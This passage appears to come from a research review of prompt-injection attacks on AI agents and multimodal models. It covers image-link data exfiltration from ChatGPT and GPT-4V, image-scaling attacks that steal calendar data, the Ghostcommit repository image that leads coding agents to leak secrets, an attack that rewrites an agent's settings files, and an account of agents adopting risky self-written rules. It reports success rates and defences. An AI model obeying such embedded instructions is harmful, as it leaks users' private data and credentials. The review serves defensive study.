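Here h_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ, v_ℓ is the learned direction for that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α makes the model more trusting and a negative α makes it less trusting, without changing the model's weights.

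They applied the shift to both the user's messages and the tool results, and ran 944 AgentDojo injection cases on six open-weight models. The attack success rates were:

| Model | α = −2 | No change | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 14.3% | 16.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.1% | 33.6% | 42.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
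| OLMo-3-7B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2.2% | 11.4% | 16.6% | 17.8% |

Lowering trust reduced compliance with injections in every model. Raising trust had a smaller and less consistent effect. It made Qwen3.5-27B and the two OLMo models more vulnerable, but not the Llama models.

The protection came from lowering trust in the tool results. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust only in the user's messages, attacks did not succeed less often, and on Qwen3.5-9B their success rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. This is a problem for the theory that friendly chat makes a later injection more likely to succeed. Even if a pleasant conversation makes a model trust its user more, that trust may not extend to a stranger's email. But the experiment changed the model's internal activity rather than the conversation, so it does not show how real chat would affect either kind of trust.

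Strong distrust also made some agents less useful. At α = −2, OLMo-3-7B's score on harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, fell from 30.3% to 7.2%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 74.8% to 70.3%. A milder setting of α = −1 reduced injection success on Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 20.8% and lowered its harmless-task score by less than one point. Raising trust to α = +2 reduced the share of AgentHarm's harmful requests that Llama-3.1-70B refused from 44.9% to 6.1%.

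In Lasnier and colleagues' tests, an ordinary AgentDojo injection succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B in 33.6% of cases without any change to trust. In *ContextLure*, Han and colleagues measured 20.3% for an ordinary injection on the same model and benchmark, and 33.8% for their own attack. The two teams used different settings, including how random the model's replies were, and may have worded the standard injection differently. Such choices can evidently affect the success rate as much as citing the user's conversation does.

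### Ordinary chats that change an agent's stored notes

Conversation might also help a later attacker by changing what an agent stores. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps notes and instructions in files between sessions. Their main scenario has no attacker. A user might say during one task that the agent doesn't need to ask before sending each message, and the agent might record this as a permanent rule.

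The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write everyday conversations of 24 turns, in English and Chinese, and ran them with four models. They also made four versions of each conversation with one injection added. The conversations contained only text. After each one they scored the changes to the agent's files:

$$\text{harm score} = \sum_f W_f\,\frac{a_f + t_f + u_f}{3}$$

Each changed file f gets three scores from 0 to 3: a_f for how far the change weakens the need for permission, t_f for how far it widens the use of tools, and u_f for how far it lets the agent act without checks. The weight W_f is 3 for the most influential files, such as the main memory, and 1 for the least influential. If the only change is to the main memory and it scores 2 on all three measures, the harm score is 6.

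| Model | Everyday chat | Average of the four versions with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.54 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 6.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.46 |

The injections made little difference on average. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the worst injected version usually scored higher than the everyday conversation alone, but for every model at least one injected version scored lower. Most of the measured harm seems to come from the everyday conversation that all the versions share.

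The invented chats may exaggerate the problem. When Xu and colleagues based 50 conversations on real ones from public collections, the scores were lower, though the agents still made some risky changes. The scoring also tends to be too strict. In a check of 40 changes, it caught 86.7% of the ones most human reviewers considered risky, but also flagged many they rated as minor.

Xu and colleagues' defence, StateGuard, has other language models review each change to the files and undo the risky ones. Its most effective version reduced the average harm score to 0.14 or less for every model and cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it also undid between 49% and 61% of the harmless changes, so the agent would lose about half of what it should remember. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable for safety and suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes. Users who had to confirm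 so many changes might start approving them without reading them.

An agent with a stored rule against asking for confirmation would probably be easier to hijack, but the study scored only the files and did not test whether the altered agents obeyed more injections.

### The missing test with images

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, two of them specifically about images, found no experiment that tests the same image injection with and without harmless turns before it. The searches did not cover news or the rest of the web. Schlarmann and Hein put the harmless turns after the image, and Das and colleagues did not test their jailbreak without its harmless opening. *VRSA* (2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn versions of a jailbreak made of several images, and reports almost the same average score over several turns (3.90) as in one (3.94). However, all of those turns were part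 of the attack rather than ordinary chat.

There is a little evidence from text. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B, which complied in 62 of 360 cases (17.2%) when the injection followed one harmless turn, compared with 28% when the injection came first. The later injections used milder wording, so the drop may be unrelated to the harmless turn. The injections were also in the user's own messages, not in outside content.

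Similar experiments on other subjects show that a fair comparison is feasible. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 68.8% of 48 reasoning tasks with its earlier replies in the context and 89.6% without them. Conversation history can thus change a model's behaviour considerably, and a few dozen matched cases can be enough to detect a large effect. An injection might even fail more often after a long chat because the model becomes worse at following any instruction.

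A test with images would also have to separate the effect of the chat's content from the effect of its length. Adding turns moves the injection further from the start of the context, and position alone can matter. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, moving an injection from the front to the end raised its success rate in code review from 53% to 87%. Replacing the friendly chat with unrelated text of the same length would control for length.

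Researchers would also need to record whether the agent saw the injection. Rashidi placed the same injection at successively later tool calls, and its success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% at the first call to 0% at the fourth. Most of the later failures occurred because the agent finished its task before reaching the injection. When the agent did reach it, 12 of 18 attacks succeeded at the first call and four of seven at the second. These are too few runs to show that the model had become more resistant.

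## Images that send private data out of a conversation

Friendly chat before an injection gives an attacker more private data to steal if the injection succeeds, whether or not it makes the model more likely to obey. Data exfiltration means sending private data from the conversation or the user's accounts to an attacker. Since 2023, researchers have demonstrated it with images in several commercial products. Most demonstrations needed only the turn in which the model read the image, and none used harmless chat to prepare the model.

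### Three conditions for a leak

An injection can leak private data only if the model has access to that data, reads untrusted content, and has a way to send data to the attacker. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In his example, an ordinary chat with Anthropic's Claude, the private data are Claude's memories of the user's past conversations. The tool that opens web pages meets the other two conditions by itself, because a page can contain hostile instructions and a request for a page can send data to the attacker.

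Opening a link sends its full address to the website, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, and websites commonly log the addresses they receive. If a model writes a user's home town into a web address and a program opens that address, whoever runs the site can find the home town in the log.

The longer the conversation, the more there is to lose:

$$\text{data at risk at turn } i = c \cdot \max(u_1, \dots, u_i) \cdot \left(m + \sum_{j=1}^{i} d_j\right)$$

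Here c is 1 if a channel can carry data out of the conversation and 0 if none can. As in the rule for Gemini's tool calls, u_j is 1 if untrusted content entered the context at turn j. The user adds d_j private details at turn j, and the model can look up m more elsewhere, such as in saved memories or email.

Suppose m is 30 and the user mentions two new details per turn. A hostile image then exposes up to 32 details if it arrives at turn 1 and up to 50 if it arrives at turn 10. Without a channel to send data out, it exposes none, however long the chat lasts. The formula gives an upper limit because the model may refuse, and a summary short enough to fit in a web address omits some details. The formula also doesn't include the chance that the attack works, which may not depend on the length of the chat.

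Starting a new chat resets the sum but not m. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger made ChatGPT send out material from the user's recent conversations and showed that it could send out stored memories the same way. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT and warns that attackers could use them to take memories and chat history from GPT-5 users. The attacks in Radware's *ZombieAgent* also reached accounts the user had connected to ChatGPT, including Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, reports that researchers made xAI's Grok leak a user's conversation history, and that xAI had not acted on the flaw after a report in June.

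### A chat summary in a web address

ChatGPT formats its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes the picture's web address in Markdown, and the chat program fetches the picture without the user clicking anything.

In October 2023 Rehberger used this feature to get data out of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes his video of the attack, which begins with a snippet of private conversation. Rehberger then uploads a cartoon of a robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. GPT-4V follows them and writes an image link to Rehberger's server, with a summary of the conversation in the web address. When the chat program tries to load the image, the summary appears in the server's log.

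The attack used two images. The cartoon contained the instructions, and the model received exactly the image the user saw. The other was just an address, included only to make the chat program contact the server.

A user who read the cartoon's speech bubbles before uploading it would have been suspicious, but careful reading is not enough protection because people can overlook text in an image. Willison's post also shows a picture by Riley Goodside that looked like a blank white square. It made GPT-4V mention a sale at a cosmetics shop but did not steal any data.

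In Rehberger's demonstration, the attacker stole the real conversation that came before the image. Nothing suggests that this conversation made the attack more likely to work. The same cartoon might have worked just as well at the start of a chat, though there would have been almost nothing to send. As with the Gemini demonstrations, one video does not show how often the attack succeeds.

### Blocking outgoing links

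Rehberger had told OpenAI about the image-link channel in April 2023, six months before he combined it with a hostile image. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft responded in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy, which limits the sites the user's browser may load material from. This stopped Bing Chat from loading most outside images. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time, and Rehberger found little interest there in a fix.

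Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes OpenAI's first remedy, added in December 2023. Before loading a picture, ChatGPT's web app now sent the picture's address to an OpenAI server for a safety check. This stopped Rehberger's original attack, which had still worked the day before. However, the check approved nine of 36 test addresses on his own server, enough to leak a few characters at a time. Leaking data this way is slow and easier to notice. Rehberger suggested limiting the number of pictures in each reply.

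Rehberger could not work out why some of his URLs passed and others failed, because OpenAI kept the rule on its server. He guessed that the rule might use a search engine's index. A Content-Security-Policy is easier for outsiders to audit because it is sent to every browser that loads the page.

The check also had to be built into each app separately, and the iPhone app did not have it. Johann Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* dates the macOS app's fix to September 2024, 17 months after his first report. By then he had shown that a false memory, combined with an open channel, could make ChatGPT keep sending out data in later chats. OpenAI had closed his earlier report about false memories because it considered them a model safety issue rather than a security issue. The later demonstration suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain, because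 a planted memory becomes a security problem once the assistant can send data out.

By June 2024 Willison had counted the same flaw in Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat, as well as ChatGPT. GitHub fixed Copilot Chat by disabling images from untrusted sites. But according to Willison, when a researcher reported the flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, Google classed it as intended behaviour.

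Data can still leak through a site on an approved list if outsiders can read the requests that the site receives. Attackers have already taken data from coding agents whose lists were too permissive.

OpenAI added further protections to ChatGPT around August 2025. Its later paper, *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, describes the mechanism, called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a web address would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its Deep Research agent.

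This fits the problem better than judging whether a site looks respectable, since a respectable site can still receive data it should not have. It also lets the agent open most links without interruption. But the software has to recognise private information in whatever form the model writes it, and a user who sees a confirmation request has to understand why the information is being sent.

Restrictions on page visits have also had gaps. In 2026, Ayush Paul found one in Anthropic's design for preventing leaks through Claude's web-page tool, a design Willison had admired.

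Even if the assistant's own app loads nothing, a messaging app that displays its replies may. Telegram and Slack contact linked sites to generate previews. The security company PromptArmor found that an agent replying through one of these apps can therefore leak private data in a link as soon as its message appears. OpenClaw, the personal agent whose stored notes Xu and colleagues studied, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. To close this channel, a developer has to control the app that displays the reply or keep links with private data out of the reply.

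### An image that changes when the system shrinks it

In the GPT-4V demonstration, the user could look at the image that the model received. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in August 2025, describes an attack in which the model receives a different image from the one the user sees. Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. Shrinking combines many pixels into one, and an attacker can use this to make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows text once the system has shrunk it.

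Trail of Bits used such a picture to steal calendar data through Gemini CLI, a version of Google's assistant that people use by typing commands. They had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets the model operate other apps. The whole attack took one turn:

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| What the user saw | An ordinary picture, which they uploaded. Gemini CLI offered no preview of the reduced version |
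| What the model received | The reduced picture, with readable instructions |
| How the data left | Gemini used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker |
| What the user had to approve | Nothing, because the default Zapier configuration approved every tool call automatically |

The stolen data came from the user's calendar, so all of the loss in the formula came from m. The harmless conversation played no part, and a user who had typed nothing private in the chat would have lost just as much.

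The hidden text also reached the model in Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark assistant and Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers. Vertex AI Studio was especially misleading because it displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from the reduced one. Besides the injection, the calendar theft required a connected account and automatic approval. Trail of Bits does not report a success rate or a response from Google.

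The attack complicates the use of resizing as a defence against altered images, because it relies on resizing to make the instructions readable. A developer who shrinks images for safety should therefore also check the reduced version for text.

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images rather than shrink them. Users would then have to shrink oversized pictures themselves before uploading, and could see the result. Switching to a shrinking method that seems harder to exploit is less reliable, because methods other than the three common ones are also open to attack.

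If a system must alter an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. This preview should work well against text that appears only after shrinking, if the user looks at it. It would do nothing against Visual Memory Injection, whose images contain no written instruction, and would be of little use when an agent opens images with nobody watching. Trail of Bits did not test how often users notice the text in a preview.

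### Requiring approval for tool calls

Trail of Bits more strongly recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before any input, especially text inside an image, can start a sensitive tool call. This rule does not depend on spotting the hostile image. In the calendar attack, the user would have seen a request to email their appointments to a stranger.

Attackers have sometimes bypassed user approval. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents did this by changing the tool's configuration. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini's voice assistant, the user answered one question while the software recorded consent to another. The confirmation step therefore has to be outside the model's control, and the model should not be able to switch it off. Ordinary software should write the request, show the recipient and the data, and accept an answer only through a separate button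 or prompt.

Users will also be tempted to turn on automatic approval, because approving every calendar lookup is tiresome. Developers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only before data leaves the user's accounts. The software must then identify which actions send data out, and designs that track data through an agent try to do this more precisely.

### Instructions in a code repository

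An image can also sit in a project's files until a coding agent opens it. On July 11, 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack of this kind, Ghostcommit, in *We put the exploit in a picture*. Ghostcommit steals the passwords and access keys in a software project's private settings file.

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* divides the attack into two stages. First, the attacker opens a pull request, which proposes a change to a shared project. It adds a conventions file, which coding agents read before they start work, and a PNG image that contains malicious instructions. The file directs the agent to the image. Human reviewers seldom open images in a code change, and the AI review tools Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default. If the project accepts the change, the instructions remain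 in the project.

The second stage begins when a developer asks a coding agent for a routine piece of code. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image and copies the secrets into the new code, disguised so that password scanners do not recognise them. The developer sees an ordinary task completed. Once they publish the code, the attacker can read the secrets in it.

This attack is staged, since the image arrives long before it takes effect, but no harmless conversation prepares the model. A single request from the developer triggers it. A long chat doesn't put more data at risk, because the attack takes a file that was there before the developer typed anything.

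Whether the secrets leaked depended heavily on the coding tool. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Claude Sonnet leaked them when it ran inside Cursor or Antigravity. Inside Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same conventions and refused on the grounds that sending out secrets would be inappropriate. Every model that the researchers tested in Claude Code refused.

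Because the model was the same, this comparison is good evidence that the software around a model can determine whether an attack succeeds, but it does not show which part of the software made the difference. Tools control which files are loaded, what the model is told about them and which actions are permitted. Sonnet's refusal included a reason, so Claude Code may have protected the user by giving the model better instructions rather than by blocking access to the file. If so, a differently worded attack might succeed. Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS gives the number of attempts or reports any changes by the companies behind Cursor and Antigravity.

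Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public projects over 90 days. Of the accepted requests, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. An outsider's chance of getting a malicious image accepted is probably much lower than 73%, because many unreviewed changes presumably come from people the project already trusts. Still, adding image reading to review tools will not help when projects accept changes without review.

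A filter on outgoing links would not stop Ghostcommit either, because the data leaves in code that the developer chooses to publish. Asking the developer to approve each file the agent writes would help only if they noticed the disguised secrets, since they had asked for a file to be written. Asking them before the agent opens the private settings file would be more useful, because a routine coding task seldom needs that file.

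Malwarebytes recommends restricting agents' access to secrets, inspecting images and other attachments, and watching for unusual attempts to read passwords. Restricting access is the most dependable because it works even when the agent follows the image's instructions. But some agents need working keys to test their code. Willison advises Antigravity users to give the agent only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

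## Visible text in an image that makes a model leak data or act

In the Ghostcommit attack, a text file directed the coding agent to the malicious image. Sizhe Chen, Yu-Lin Tsai and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Meta studied a harder case in *Repeat-After-Me*, where the attacker controls only the image. The model opens it while carrying out an unrelated request from an honest user. With black-box access, the attacker can try images on the model and read its replies but cannot see its weights. The attack uses readable text in the image to influence the form of the model's reply, instead of trying to make it abandon the user's task.

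### Why commands in images often fail

Chen and colleagues found that a command usually works less well in a picture than in an email, even though current multimodal models read text in pictures very well. One likely reason is that the user has already asked for something specific, such as the date on a form. Models may also have had less training in following instructions from images than from typed text, and may treat words in a picture as material to report.

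Many earlier experiments left out this competing request. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in photographs and controlled GPT-4-turbo's output in up to 64% of cases, but their tests gave the model no other task.

A harmful action also requires precision. To delete a file or pay a bill, the model must produce a tool call with the right format, function name and arguments, and a call with one misspelt argument may do nothing. Promoting a product requires less precision because the image only has to change the general direction of an answer.

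Attackers who alter pixels have a further problem, because they usually have to develop the image on open models and hope that it works on a commercial one. This often succeeds with image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of K labels. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens can write

$$N^L$$

different replies of L tokens. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a 20-token tool call, that is 10^100 possibilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why altered images transfer so poorly. The count exaggerates the difficulty, since a model that has just read a tool's description is far more likely to write a valid call than a random string, but small differences between models can still spoil an exact target.

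The researchers tried four earlier or adapted methods on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two that altered pixels using open models never worked. The third, CoTTA, succeeded in at most 10% of cases. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) had found it more effective than its predecessors on several commercial models. The fourth method wrote plain-language commands into the image, following examples from VPI-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, and succeeded in at most 18% of cases.

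These low rates do not refute the original studies, because the goals were different. Ding and colleagues tested image captions and answers to questions about images, which do not require a working tool call. Success also depended on the model. The plain-language commands made the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B reveal private data in 53% of cases, but never made the three commercial models do so.

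### Private data and tool calls

Chen and colleagues used 100 questions about document images in each scenario. Each test was a single turn with one image and no prior conversation.

In the private-data scenario, the system prompt contained details about an invented person, such as health conditions and financial events, and an instruction not to reveal them. The attacker tried to extract ten details from each of ten profiles without knowing the answers. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the correct detail.

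In the tool-call scenario, the system prompt described a tool from AgentDojo or InjecAgent and told the model to use it only if the user's request required it. An attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments. Offering to call the tool, or writing code that would call it, counted as a failure.

| Model | Private detail revealed | Tool call, best earlier method | Tool call, new method without revision | Tool call, full attack |
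|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 18% | 32% | 85% |

Three open-weight models did no better, with rates of 82% to 100% for private data and 85% to 100% for tool calls.

The full attack adapts over up to 1,600 attempts per case. These repeated attempts account for nearly all of its success with tool calls on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Without them, the new method did slightly worse on GPT-5.5 than plain-language commands, which were not refined in a comparable way. The gap between 18% and 47% or 85% therefore overstates the benefit of the idea itself. The idea matters more for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where at least half of the successful attacks needed only the first round of attempts, compared with a median of 17 rounds for Claude Opus 4.7.

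The private-data rates measure how often the model discloses private data in its reply, which does not always mean the attacker receives it. In a private chat, the attacker would still need a way to extract the data, such as an image link. A harmful tool call needs no such step if the call itself pays a bill or deletes a file.

### When the attacker cannot test on the target

In the main experiment, the attacker could test images on the same model with the user's actual request. Someone who sends a document to a stranger usually knows neither the model nor the request. Chen and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time for tool calls:

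| How the attacker developed the injection | Success on GPT-5.5 | Success on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| On the same model, with the actual request and image | 47% | 85% |
| On Claude Opus 4.7 instead | 20% | 39% |
| On the same model, with a different request and image | 30% | 56% |

The paper also states that 46% of the injections that worked on Claude worked on Gemini, which seems to be a mistake. The 46% is Gemini's 39% divided by its original 85%. Only 47 injections had worked on Claude, so if the researchers tried only those and 39 worked on Gemini, 83% would have transferred.

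The experiments did not include an attacker who knows neither the model nor the request. If these two gaps in knowledge reduced success independently, the success rate would be about 13% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only a rough guess, but even the lower rate would be serious if an attacker could send the same document to thousands of people.

### An image that changes an agent's settings

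The study's staged attack targets OpenClaw, the personal agent whose stored notes Xu and colleagues examined. The agent's owner has connected it to a public channel on Discord, a group chat service, and the attacker is another member of that channel. OpenClaw labels messages from other members as untrusted, and its system prompt forbids following instructions in outside data.

| Stage | What the attacker sends | What the agent does |
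|---|---|---|
| First message | Text and an image | Changes one of its own settings files |
| Until somebody notices | Nothing | Loads the changed file into its system prompt at each launch |
| Later message | A request that the changed file now permits | Carries out the request |

The first message causes no immediate damage, but it adds a stranger's words to the system prompt, which has more authority than any message in the channel.

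Chen and colleagues measured only the first stage, using a simulated version of the agent and 100 different changes to its files. An attack succeeded if the agent made the exact change and wrote nothing else that might alert people in the channel.

| What the attacker sent | Success on GPT-5.5 | Success on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0% | 32% |
| Text with an image | 90% | 100% |

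They then tried the whole attack on a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agent ended up downloading and running a malicious script. This was one demonstration, so the complete attack's success rate is unknown, but it shows that a changed file can make OpenClaw obey a later harmful request, a possibility Xu and colleagues did not test.

The text-only attacks included invented conversations meant to win the model's trust, a tactic similar to ChatInject. No text-only attack worked on GPT-5.5, even after many revisions. The successful attack combined an image with simpler text that posed as a message from the agent's owner, so a long invented conversation was unnecessary once the attacker added an image.

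This does not rule out an effect from trust-building. The researchers did not compare the same image with and without an invented conversation, and they did not report separate success rates for text attacks that used one. They also did not hold a real, harmless conversation before the attack, so the experiment cannot show whether a friendly chat would have made the agent easier to control.

It is also unclear why adding the image helped so much, especially since models generally obey typed text more readily than text in images. There was no image-only condition, so the image's effect may have depended on the impersonation in the accompanying message. Or OpenClaw's defences may have been weaker for images, because its warnings surrounded the text messages. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which covers the theft of stored documents through instructions in an image, points out that common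 injection detectors examine text, not pixels. If weaker image defences explain the result, developers could gain a lot by applying their existing text checks to words in images.

### Defences against readable text

Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences on the images from the tool-call scenario. One was heavy JPEG compression, which reduced success only moderately. The others were:

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
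|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| Tell the model to call a tool only if the user asks | 8% | 46% | 18% |
| Shrink the image, then enlarge it again | 25% | 4% | 57% |
| Add a transcript of the image's text, with suspected injections removed | 19% | 38% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about instructions found only in the image | 3% | 32% | 16% |
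| Add a full transcript, marked as untrusted before and after | 6% | 21% | 5% |

A defence that works for one model may do little for another. Each model had at least one defence that cut the attack's success rate to 5% or less, but that defence differed between models. Telling the model to call tools only at the user's request greatly helped Claude and Gemini but left GPT-5.5 almost unprotected. A developer who switches models would therefore have to retest the defences.

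The full transcript gave the most consistent protection, although it repeated the injected text. The filtered transcript did worse, perhaps because the model could still read the injection in the original image and nothing marked it as untrusted. Consistent with this explanation, adding a warning improved the results for all three models, though only slightly for GPT-5.5.

All these rates probably underestimate how often an attacker who knows about the defence would succeed, because the researchers developed the images against undefended models and did not revise them afterwards. They also do not report how the defences affected the answers to users' questions. A strong warning might lead a model to ignore an instruction on a form that the user wanted it to follow.

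In these tests, the image came with the user's message, where instructions normally have more authority than in a tool's output. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker when a tool returns the image, but they did not test this.

### What developers report for newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI published injection results for newer models in September 2026. Neither company's main results include a separate rate for instructions inside images or for injections that follow several turns of conversation. The closest tests involve agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since on-screen text can reach the model in an image.

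Both companies used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions. In one competition, according to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

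The benchmark covers coding, screen use and other tool use. It estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. In the table below, the first three rows come from this benchmark and the rest from Anthropic's other tests. The sources are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Gemini figure also comes from Anthropic's document.

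| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards against injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Any included in the public service | 9.2% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | On | 36 of 40 scenarios; 12.80% of attempts |
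| Screen use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | On | 2 of 14 scenarios; 0.07% of attempts |
| Web browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | On | 0 of 110 scenarios |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare because both tests allowed the same number of attempts and used attack sets of almost the same size (1,804 for Fable and 1,810 for Astra). Fable did better even without its specific protections against injection. But its other safety classifiers sent 23% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the test measured the two models together.

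Results from a fixed set of attacks are also weak evidence of how a model will handle an attacker who adapts. Anthropic ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios with Fable 5.1's injection safeguards off. The earlier version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and the later one in 56.87%. Turning the safeguards on reduced the later version's rate to 12.80%, but with 200 attempts it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios.

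With the safeguards off, every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8. Those failures endanger a user's files as much as failures by Fable 5.1 would. Fable answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. This is encouraging, but a classifier chose which requests Fable answered, so the result doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted the rest.

The screen-use result suggests progress. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting reached a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, compared with 2 out of 14 for Fable 5.1 in September. Part of the difference may come from changes to the attacker or the scenarios. The browsing test was less demanding because Anthropic developed those attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them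 to Fable.

In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of at least one success against Astra in 15 attempts and a 34% chance in 200. Real attempts are not independent, since some tasks are easier to attack than others and a skilled attacker learns from failure.

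OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers who change their approach over several turns and, separately, against harmful requests that combine text and images. The user is the attacker in both tests, so the results cover jailbreaks and harmful requests but not an image containing an attack in an honest user's chat.

One search found no injection results for Google's Gemini 4 models, though some may exist. Older figures from SecurityWeek show some improvement between earlier generations. In a test with emails, one adaptive attack succeeded in 99.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

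Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method more relevant to staged attacks, in which Google develops an injection and then tests it with many different conversation histories. The attacker does not know what the user has said, so the injection must extract private information regardless of the conversation's content. Comparing the results with those from an empty history could show whether earlier conversation makes an injection more effective.

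The developers' figures cannot be compared directly with those in *Repeat-After-Me*, whose attack had up to 1,600 attempts, used images in every case and targeted older models without added defences. The fall from 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore does not measure progress against hostile images. Anthropic's figures are also one version behind, because the company released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

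## Giving images and documents less authority over the model

Several defences against injection are designed to give outside content less authority while still letting the model read it. Some train the model to rank its sources. Others change the form in which the content arrives, or adjust the model's internal activity as it writes.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, likens a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. The paper proposes giving instructions different privileges, as real operating systems do with programs, so that a model follows the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such a ranking, the chain of command, which gives every instruction an authority level. In April 2026, the chain ranked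 the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results, which had no authority of their own.

That order comes from *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), in which Gros and Gleave tested whether developers can rely on it. If models had fully learned the ranking, suspicious text should do the least harm inside a tool result. They had seven models grade answers that contained text meant to win an undeserved grade. Moving the answer into a tool result made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference.

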